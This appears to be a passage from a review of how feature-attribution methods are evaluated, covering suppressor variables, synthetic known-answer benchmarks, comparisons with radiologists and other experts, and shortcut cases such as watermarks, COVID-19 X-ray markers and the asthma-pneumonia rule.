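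Permutation importance does not reliably answer either question. In Ewald and colleagues' counterexample, x₁ and the target are independent, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the model computes x₁ − x₂. The output is always zero, and the average squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 3, so x₁ gets an importance of 2. Yet x₁ is unrelated to the target, whether or not x₂ is known, so it isn't a suppressor. They found a similar problem in a linear model trained on simulated data. The model learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features unrelated to the target, and permutation importance marked both as relevant.

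A researcher who calls a suppressor important therefore has to say what the score describes. It could describe one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the relationship between the features and the target in the population, a distinction Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) make in *xplainfi*, a software package for calculating importance scores. The researcher should also say whether the method changes a feature alone or together with correlated features, and whether it retrains the model.

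A researcher who calls the same score an error has to say what the score was meant to do and why that requires a marginal association. The researcher also has to specify the population, the test, the smallest association that counts, and how to treat features that are informative only together. Molnar and colleagues recommend stating such goals in detail before the analysis, which they say is often not done.

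## What do tests with a known answer show?

The formulas in the previous sections apply to problems small enough to solve on paper. For larger ones, researchers test attribution methods on data they construct themselves, because nobody has a complete list of the informative features in real data. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, decided against asking experts to mark the relevant features instead. Experts may overlook a real pattern that a model has found, or mark a pattern that appeared only by chance in a small earlier study, so an attribution method could score badly even when it is correct.

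In a known-answer benchmark, the experimenter puts information about the target into chosen features, trains a model and measures how much of the attribution falls on those features. The result still depends on what the experimenter counts as correct. Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe co-wrote five of the seven studies below, and they usually use a disputed standard, marginal association with the target.

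### A suppressor in an 8 × 8 image

Wilming and colleagues designed their 2021 benchmark around a suppressor. Each image has 64 pixels and belongs to one of two classes. The class affects the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor affects the upper left and upper right, so the upper right corner is a suppressor for the upper left. The noise also has weaker correlations that link the other pixels.

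The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right. The researchers scored the attributions by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninformative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

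LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, and pattern-based methods, which use each feature's covariance with the model's output, came close to 1. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, so they ranked pixels with no information about the class above pixels with a nearly clean signal.

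A method can have an AUROC of only 0.6 without highlighting any wrong pixels. Suppose it highlights a fifth of the informative pixels and nothing else. The other four-fifths tie with the uninformative pixels, so its AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Permutation importance tended to highlight only a few pixels, so Wilming and colleagues also measured what share of the highest-scoring pixels were informative, which doesn't penalize leaving informative pixels out. On this measure, the gap between the methods narrowed, but their order stayed similar.

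The success of the pattern-based methods is limited evidence in their favor. The test defines the correct pixels as those that covary with the class, and in this linear problem the same pixels covary with the output of a good model. The result confirms that these methods find marginal associations, but it cannot show that marginal association is the right standard.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

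Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to neural networks and nonlinear problems. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from Tetris. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T near the top left indicates one class, and an L near the bottom right indicates the other.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background instead of adding to it.
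- **Moving shapes:** the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four orientations.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear in every image, each with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match.

The background is independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, or a photograph. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel just outside a shape then shares noise with the pixels inside it. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background and tested 16 attribution methods on up to three types of model. They used only models that were at least about 80% accurate, and only images that the models classified correctly.

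The attributions were usually worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. On the moving-shapes and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that has no access to the model. The pattern-based methods did well on the linear task but worse when the shapes moved, and no method was best in every case.

Suppressors may not explain the whole drop. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes in each setting until the models were accurate enough. In the moving-shapes task, where the drop was clearest, the shapes had a weight of 0.575 with independent noise but only 0.375 with smoothed noise. In the multiplicative task, the weights were 0.64 and 0.04. So with smoothed noise, the shapes were fainter as well as surrounded by suppressors. The XOR task is a fairer comparison because its weight was 0.1 with both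 kinds of noise.

The scoring of the XOR task also departs from the group's usual standard. As with the hallway switches, no single pixel has a marginal association with the class, so by that standard every nonzero score would be an error. Clark and colleagues instead count the pixels in both shapes as correct, although they describe this as equivalent to the 2021 criterion. Their choice is sensible, because a model cannot solve the task without those pixels, but in making it they concede the main objection to the property.

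### Brain scans with artificial lesions

Oliveira and colleagues took brain scans from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice, made to look like the bright spots that often appear in ageing brains. The lesions in a slice were either all round or all irregular, and a neural network had to classify each slice as one or the other. The researchers first trained the network on either everyday photographs or brain scans, then adapted it to the lesion task to five different degrees.

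All but the least adapted networks were more than 90% accurate. For each of the 2,371 test slices that every network classified correctly, the researchers selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as there were lesion pixels and checked how many were inside lesions. Even for accurate networks, results ranged from very good to very poor from slice to slice. Among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans had better attributions than those first trained on photographs.

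The brain tissue around a lesion could act as a suppressor, because it helps a network estimate what the tissue under the lesion looked like. But the experiment had no version of the data without suppressors, so it cannot show how many of the errors they caused.

The scoring can also give a faithful attribution a low score when the network uses only part of the evidence. All the lesions in a slice have the same type, so one is enough to determine the class. If a network used only one of four equally large lesions, an attribution that highlighted just that lesion would be faithful but might score only 25%.

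### Sentences that differ only in gender

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a similar test for text, *GECOBench*. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. In one dataset they changed only the words that refer to the subject, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" became "He touches the heart of his aunt". In the other they changed every gendered word, so "aunt" also became "uncle". They then trained BERT, a widely used language model, to identify which version each sentence was.

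The changed words are the correct answers, and the score is the share of the total attribution that falls on them. After training, the BERT models were 90% to 99% accurate on the first dataset and about 99% or better on the second. Most attribution methods put less than 25% of the attribution on the changed words in the first dataset, and often more than 25% in the second. Integrated gradients scored highest on every BERT model and beat random scores. But no method scored as high as the plain covariance between each word and the target, which is calculated without the model.

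The 25% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many words changed. In the example about the aunt, two of the seven words change, so spreading the attribution evenly would put 29% on them. In a long sentence with one changed pronoun, an even spread would put a much smaller share on that pronoun.

The model can also cause a low score. BERT's original training text contains gender stereotypes, so BERT might associate "kitchen" with women. If it still relied on that association, a faithful attribution would highlight "kitchen" and score lower. Retraining BERT's embeddings, the numbers that represent words, improved the scores even though accuracy was already high. This is consistent with BERT relying on stereotypes, but Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't tell whether such an attribution comes from real bias in the model or from something else.

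On the first dataset, the benchmark also counts it as an error to credit words that have no marginal association with the target, even if the model needs them. In "She prepares dinner in the kitchen while he is outside fixing the car", for example, the model has to determine which pronoun refers to the subject. Words such as "while" help with this, but they have no marginal association with the target because they appear equally often in all three versions.

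### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In *Feature salience*, Clark and three colleagues changed the role of one feature during training and checked whether the attributions changed with it. They did this instead of deciding in advance which pixels were correct.

One experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of the training data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. In the third, there was no watermark. The experiment trained 25 neural networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

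The networks did learn different things. The table gives their AUROC for telling dogs from cats, which is the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat.

| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: on half of each | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

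The networks in the first row learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They did best when the watermark still indicated a dog and much worse when it no longer did. An attribution method that reveals what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in networks for which it was uninformative.

To test this, the researchers made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image, ignoring the sign of the scores. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark, and adding the watermark raised it to about 2 regardless of how the network had been trained.

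The next table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explains (R²). LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, which the researchers tested with two rules.

| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Informative or uninformative in training | Informative, uninformative or absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
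| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The watermark's attribution depended far more on whether it was present in the test image than on whether it had been informative in training. Networks that had learned the shortcut gave it slightly more importance, but the difference was too small to identify those networks. The last column is larger because the watermark got the most attribution in networks that had never encountered it, so training had some effect, but not one that would help an auditor find shortcuts.

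This pattern also counts against suppression as the main cause. Attribution in the watermark's area was lower in networks trained with an uninformative watermark than in networks trained without one. Suppression should have made it higher, because the first group would have benefited from learning to cancel the watermark. The researchers conclude that the main cause is salience, or how much something stands out through brightness or contrast. Treating each pixel's brightness as its importance gave a similar result, with the watermark's presence explaining 51% of the variation.

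They checked this by reversing the pixel scale, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures were the same, and networks trained on them did about as well as before. But with gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area. Integrated gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible change. The weight-times-value formula for linear models suggests why, since reversing the scale turns large values into small ones. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, perhaps because they respond more to its edges.

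A second experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and changed the lightness of whole images. When dark images indicated animals and bright images indicated vehicles, the networks learned this shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. But for every method except deconvolution, the share of attribution given to lightness rose with the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the networks had learned.

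The experiment was a weak test of suppression because there was little to suppress. On images where half of each class had the watermark, networks trained on such images had an AUROC of 0.886, and networks trained without it had 0.871. Learning to handle the watermark therefore raised AUROC by only 0.015. A strong suppressor might well get more attribution than this one.

Ignoring the signs of the scores may also have hidden a difference between the networks. A network that has learned the shortcut should use the watermark as evidence for a dog, while one trained on an uninformative watermark would not be expected to. The watermark's scores could be similar in size in both networks even if only the first network's scores were consistently in favour of "dog".

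### The horse photographs

These results affect one of the best-known successes of feature attribution. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a model that classified photographs of horses and cars. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues credited the method with revealing that the model relied on the watermark.

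*Feature salience* used layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings, and the watermark stood out even in networks trained without watermarks. If a method highlights watermarks whether or not they were informative in training, a highlighted watermark is only weak evidence that a model has learned a shortcut. The horse heatmap could have looked much the same if the watermark had been equally common on horses and cars.

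The horse model may still have used the watermark, which was a real shortcut in the data and easy to learn. The heatmap also helped by showing that the watermark was worth checking. But the evidence for a shortcut has to come from elsewhere, such as counting how often the watermark appears in each class, or adding and removing it to see whether the prediction changes. In the cat and dog experiment, the drop in performance when the watermark became uninformative revealed the shortcut, not the attributions.

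The same doubt applies wherever the informative part of an image is also the most conspicuous. Brain lesions often stand out from the tissue around them, so a method could highlight them without reflecting what the model has learned. Such highlighting could have inflated the scores in the benchmark with artificial lesions. The Laplace filter's strong results on tetrominoes show that a method can score well by detecting edges alone.

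### Tests from outside the group

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) instead count a feature as correct if the model must have used it. They replaced the labels on photographs of bird species with random ones, then altered part of each positively labelled image, for example by blurring it or adding a watermark. The birds now gave no information about the label, so an accurate model had to rely on the altered region.

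Scrambling the labels avoids a mistake that Zhou and colleagues found in earlier work. Another team had put dogs and birds on different backgrounds and assumed that an accurate model must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues showed that a model could do well on that data using the animals alone, so the answer the team treated as correct might have been wrong.

About 70 of the 100 trained models were more than 95% accurate. In these models, nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution there, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so evenly spread scores would have placed 40% there. Methods often did better when the clue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one.

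This supports the idea that salience matters, but when the researchers varied how visible the alterations were, attribution rose consistently with visibility only for SHAP with watermarks. The other combinations of method and alteration showed no clear trend. Salience may therefore strongly influence some methods and some kinds of image without being a general explanation.

Zhou and colleagues' standard does not entirely avoid the problem of suppressors. If the alteration makes one region brighter, the rest of the photograph can act as a suppressor by showing the original lighting. Using the rest of the photograph could therefore help a model predict accurately, but the benchmark would count any attribution to it as a mistake.

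In a cleaner test, they gave random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model with over 97% accuracy had to be using the articles, and it needed no other words to interpret them. They then examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to its representation of the review. Some researchers treat these weights as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average.

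*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tests attribution methods on tabular data with 20 features, only five or six of which affect the target. The correct attribution is known from the formula that generated the data. In the linear task, SHAP gave 16% of the attribution to irrelevant features and LIME gave them 17%. In a task based on products of features, the figures were 50% and 63%, still better than an even spread, which would give irrelevant features 70%. Katakam's own new method had the lowest figures, 7% and 40%, so these need independent confirmation.

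The irrelevant features in this benchmark are pure noise, so none of them is a suppressor. Attribution methods can evidently give uninformative features high scores for other reasons, possibly including overfitting. In the two nonlinear tasks, the models reached 100% accuracy on the training data but only about 85% on new data. Katakam explains this gap by the random errors deliberately added to the labels. But a model that reproduces every randomly altered label has memorised chance patterns, and it may have used the irrelevant features to do so. In that case, some of the attribution to those features was faithful to the model.

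### What the scores have in common

The table shows what each benchmark counts as correct and whether the features it counts as wrong could include a suppressor. It omits the watermark experiment, which has no fixed set of correct pixels.

| Data | Counted as correct | Suppressors among the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 images | Pixels with a marginal association | Yes, by design |
| Tetrominoes | Pixels in the shapes | Yes, with smoothed noise |
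| Brain scans | Pixels in the lesions | Probably, in the surrounding tissue |
| Gendered sentences | Changed words | Not clearly, but some words help identify the subject |
| Altered bird photographs | The altered region | Probably, for changes such as brightness |
| Tables of numbers | Features in the formula | No |

In all six, attribution methods gave substantial importance to features that the researchers counted as wrong. This held for several kinds of data and more than one definition of correct, so it is good evidence against assuming that a highlighted feature is informative. There is much less evidence that suppressors are usually the cause. The 8 × 8 images isolate the effect of suppressors best, but only for linear models. The tetromino images provide some evidence for neural networks, although the change in the strength of the shapes makes it harder to interpret.

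Some of the criticism comes from people who helped develop the methods. Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the developers of layer-wise relevance propagation, co-wrote both the 2021 benchmark paper and the horse study. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who introduced LIME with two colleagues, co-wrote Zhou and colleagues' paper. That paper recommends that, before anyone relies on an attribution, developers train a model that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. The watermark experiment suggests also training a second model that gains nothing from using the feature, to check that the method does not highlight it there.

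## What happens when attributions are compared with expert judgement?

Real data do not come with labels showing which features are relevant, so researchers often ask experts to judge this. Some ask experts to mark the relevant features before seeing any attribution, then measure how well the marks and the attribution agree. Others ask experts to rate finished attributions. Marking takes longer, but the attribution cannot influence the expert's judgement. Rating lets experts recognise a sensible feature they would not have thought to mark, but a convincing attribution may also sway them.

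Both designs test plausibility. When an attribution differs from an expert's judgement, the method may have highlighted something the model doesn't use, the model may have learned the wrong thing, or the expert may have missed a real pattern. Few studies can distinguish between these explanations.

### Outlines on chest X-rays

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared attributions with markings that radiologists had made beforehand. They trained neural networks to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and made heatmaps with seven attribution methods. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images, and the researchers treated these outlines as correct. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree.

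The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping its brightest part. They measured its overlap with the correct outline, which is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. They also measured the hit rate, the share of images in which the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the correct outline.

Grad-CAM generally came closest to the radiologists. It scores positions in one of the network's last layers, where each position covers a large patch of the image, so its heatmaps are blurry. On average, its overlap was 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate 29.4% worse. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. But for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists'. Consolidation appears as a cloudy patch with no sharp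 edge, so two radiologists can easily outline it differently.

The networks were very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers (AUROC 0.969), but the highest-scoring pixel was on the device in only 36% of images. The fault may lie with the method, since a blurry heatmap can easily peak just beside a thin tube, or with the model, if it recognises very ill patients, who are more likely to have tubes. The overlap with radiologists' outlines was also low, at 0.16, perhaps partly because a radiologist marks the whole tube while a network may detect it from only a short piece. Saporta and colleagues, who tested the model and the method in combination, acknowledge that they can't easily tell which of the two causes such failures.

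The design also counts any highlighted suppressor as a mistake. If a network used the brightness of the shoulder to correct for the X-ray's exposure, a faithful heatmap would highlight the shoulder, but no radiologist would outline it as part of a lung lesion.

When a heatmap disagrees with a radiologist, one way to rule out a faulty attribution method as the cause is to build the heatmap into the model. *MedicalPatchNet*, a newer design, divides a chest X-ray into patches, classifies each one independently and averages the results, so each patch's score is exactly what it contributes to the prediction. A patch could still act as a suppressor, because a model can cancel noise just by adding up separate contributions, as the linear model in the two-feature problem does.

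Agreement with radiologists is hard to interpret too. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared heatmaps with experts' outlines of pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The best method scored 0.224 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers also averaged the outlines from the training and validation images and used the resulting picture for every patient. This picture scored 0.142, which matched or beat most of the attribution methods, although it depended on neither the model nor the patient's X-ray. A heatmap can evidently agree with experts to some extent just by highlighting where the condition usually occurs.

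The same study also made heatmaps from networks with random weights. For two of the methods, these heatmaps agreed with the experts at least as well as those from trained networks. This does count against the two methods, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about pneumothorax.

*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye movements instead of outlines, recording where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one measure, which corrects for places that people look at in every image, Grad-CAM's heatmaps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. With this comparison, a heatmap might get some credit for highlighting a region that a radiologist checks only to judge the exposure. But radiologists also look at healthy tissue to rule a disease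 out, so a match does not show that the network and the radiologist rely on the same evidence.

### Written explanations and expert criteria

Outlines take a lot of expert time and apply only to the images the experts marked. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) instead uses general criteria from experts to score language models' written explanations. Such explanations differ from feature attributions, but both raise the question of whether a model's apparent reasons resemble an expert's. The seven tasks range from classifying supernovae to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid deterioration more likely.

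Another language model scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into claims and rejects any that the data don't support or that don't help explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and judges how well each group captures its criterion. A claim gets 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims. An explanation with one full match, one partial match and two claims with no match would score 1.5 / 4 = 0.375.

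Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 cases per task. With plain prompts, the models' average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 on the four tasks in cosmology and psychology, and from 0.32 to 0.76 on the three medical tasks. Prompts that asked for more elaborate reasoning didn't reliably help.

The scores had no consistent relationship with accuracy, even though the benchmark was large enough to detect a moderate correlation of 0.3. So on these tasks, an explanation that resembles an expert's reasoning gives little reason to believe the answer. The benchmark tests only the text of the explanation, and a model can write a textbook explanation for a prediction it reached another way.

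The criteria may also favour conventional reasons. A language model drafted them from the research literature, and the experts left about 90% unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but it is easy to approve a list that looks plausible. In the benchmark's example, an explanation scores badly partly because it cites a patient's age of 37, which clinicians would not prioritise as a sign of sepsis. A good model might still need the age to judge whether the patient's blood pressure is normal, as in the case described by Haufe and colleagues.

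### Good ratings and better decisions

Experts can like explanations that do little to improve their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for understandability and trust. It also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

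Explanations can help experts diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer, but the benefit seems to be small and uneven. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports an experiment in which the AI's predictions raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but explanations produced no significant further gain. In a later experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

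All these experiments test the person and the AI together. They provide little evidence about whether the explanations were faithful, because a heatmap that highlights a tumour may help a surgeon even if the network never used those pixels.

A rating study is more informative if it includes explanations that ought to fail, because anyone who rates a random explanation as highly as a real one is not learning anything about the model from it. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists rated the usefulness of 160 heatmaps, of which ten were random and ten came from outlines of the pneumothorax. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the importance scores among the features and gave the results to clinicians without warning them.

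Baer and colleagues simulated the classifier and the heatmaps, which let them test the person separately from the model and the attribution method. Participants predicted the classifier's decisions with 69% accuracy when the heatmap fully overlapped the decisive region. Accuracy was 54% at 70% overlap and 53% at 55% overlap, barely better than guessing. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people reached 80% accuracy, and 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the classifier used.

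Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% when the overlap was 70%, and 37% when it was 55%. They weren't experts, and the researchers designed the task so that prior knowledge couldn't help. A specialist might notice that a heatmap was in the wrong place, or think of a reason why it made sense there.

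### Too much trust and too little

Explanations can make people more willing to follow a model without making them better at judging it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

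*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). The explanations therefore helped overall, but only because they made people more likely to follow correct advice.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2023 randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations did not prevent the harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and that biased predictions with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This is strong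 evidence against relying on experts to notice a fault unprompted, because the fault was real and the clinicians were shown explanations.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow such advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. But according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts also tend to discount even advice that is better than their own judgement, and professional forecasters have become less accurate as a result.

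An expert reviewing attributions may approve a faulty model because the highlighted features look familiar, or reject a sound one because it relies on a suppressor or on a pattern the expert has never encountered.

### Port numbers

Models that identify which application produced a piece of internet traffic can have a fault that goes unnoticed because the features they use are familiar. Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, studied such models by interviewing network experts and doing their own analysis of a standard dataset. Each packet of data has port numbers, which help direct it to the right program. In this dataset, 87% of the combinations of ports and protocol occurred with only one application, so a model could learn which ports each application happened to use during recording.

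A neural network trained without IP addresses was 93.6% accurate. When the researchers also hid the ports and the numbers that keep packets in order, its accuracy fell to 50.2%. A different model that received only the ports and one of those ordering numbers reached 93.3%. The neural network could have done nearly as well without any of these fields, since it reached 91.1% when retrained without them.

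An expert might easily approve of a traffic classifier whose attributions highlight the port. Early classifiers identified applications by their well-known ports, which worked until applications began to share and change ports. To recognise the problem, an expert has to know about modern networks and how the dataset was made. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that an expert who learns that a model identifies Spotify by its destination port may conclude that this is an artefact of the data.

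Expert knowledge can also explain an attribution that looks odd. The researchers found that only the first few bytes of the encrypted content received much importance. Properly encrypted data look random, so a network expert would expect most of the content to be useless to the model.

This work tests the models and the dataset but does not measure how often experts judge attributions correctly. The strongest evidence of a shortcut came from hiding the fields and from training a model on almost nothing but those fields.

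### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known example of a surprising feature in medicine came from a system's readable rules, not from an attribution method. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The pattern was real, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The model could therefore have accurately predicted who died under the existing system, but using it to decide who could stay at home would have been dangerous.

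Neural networks were the most accurate models in the comparison, but nobody could interpret what they had learned. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could fix that, but they worried about what other patterns might be hidden, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a transparent model on the records of 14,199 patients. It calculates risk by adding up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can read each part directly. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based system had no rule about it. Caruana and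 colleagues suspect that these patients also get faster and more aggressive care, but they say this still needs investigation.

The curve for heart rate was also strange, but for a simpler reason. The model did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120 because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The dataset apparently stored normal rates as 0.

These discoveries depended on having a readable model, checking the data and knowing how hospitals treat asthma. An attribution method applied to the neural networks might have revealed the same pattern by giving asthma a negative score, but the score would not have explained it. A doctor might be just as surprised by the negative scores for a high BMI in Martin and Haufe's diabetes simulation, where nothing was wrong with the prediction. Checking the data would distinguish the two cases, because asthma patients did die less often, whereas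 people with a high BMI had diabetes more often.

### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

Attribution played a larger part in exposing shortcuts in models that detected COVID-19, but tests on data from new sources had already suggested a problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks as earlier teams had, with X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on images from other hospitals.

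The researchers tested some alternative explanations for the drop, such as the complexity of the network, and none accounted for it. They then made heatmaps, some of which highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the image edges or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Radiologists do not routinely use the edges to look for COVID-19, and the letters have nothing to do with the disease.

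The letters are also conspicuous, and the watermark experiment suggests that an attribution method may highlight a conspicuous object whatever the model has learned. To test directly whether the model used the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between images of infected and uninfected patients. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the marker more common among infected patients, and fell when it received the one more common among uninfected patients. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

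The swaps showed that the networks used the letters. The letters were a shortcut because their style differed between the two sources, and that difference wouldn't reliably indicate infection elsewhere. The researchers also moved the collarbone region to the top of an image, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The networks had apparently learned how each source positioned its patients.

Attribution helped by suggesting what to test. It may be even more useful when a model performs well at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in positioning between infected and uninfected patients was similar in their first and second collections of X-rays, so a network that relied on positioning could pass a test on new data. An expert looking at the heatmaps might notice that the network was relying on positioning.

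### How much a surprise is worth

Published cases cannot show how often an expert's surprise is justified, because a team that wrongly rejects a sound model may never discover the mistake. That frequency depends on how often sound models, as well as flawed ones, surprise experts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of models are faulty, and that 70% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones surprise the expert. Of 1,000 models, 200 are faulty, and 140 of these are surprising. Of the 800 sound models, 80 are surprising. So 140 of the 220 surprising models are faulty, and a surprise raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 64%.

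Now suppose that many sound models rely on suppressors or other patterns that the expert doesn't know, so that 50% of sound models are surprising. There are then 400 surprising sound models and still 140 surprising faulty ones. The probability that a surprising model is faulty is 140 / 540, or 26%.

| Sound models that surprise the expert | Probability of a fault after a surprise | Probability of a fault without a surprise |
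|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 8% |
| 30% | 37% | 10% |
| 50% | 26% | 13% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% |

In the third row, surprise is still evidence of a fault, but an expert who rejected every surprising model would discard 400 sound models to catch 140 faulty ones. A lack of surprise also becomes weaker evidence that a model is sound. In the last row, sound and faulty models are equally likely to surprise the expert, so the expert's reaction doesn't help tell them apart.

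If faulty models often give attributions that look familiar to the expert, a surprising attribution can even lower the probability that a model is faulty. Suppose that 40% of faulty models surprise the expert, compared with 50% of sound ones, perhaps because many faulty models rely on plausible shortcuts such as port numbers. Then 80 faulty models and 400 sound ones surprise the expert, so the probability of a fault after a surprise is 17%, lower than the original 20%.

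No study appears to have measured these rates for experts reviewing attributions. Doing so would require faulty and sound models, including sound ones that use suppressors. The rates would probably vary with the expert, the field and the attribution method.

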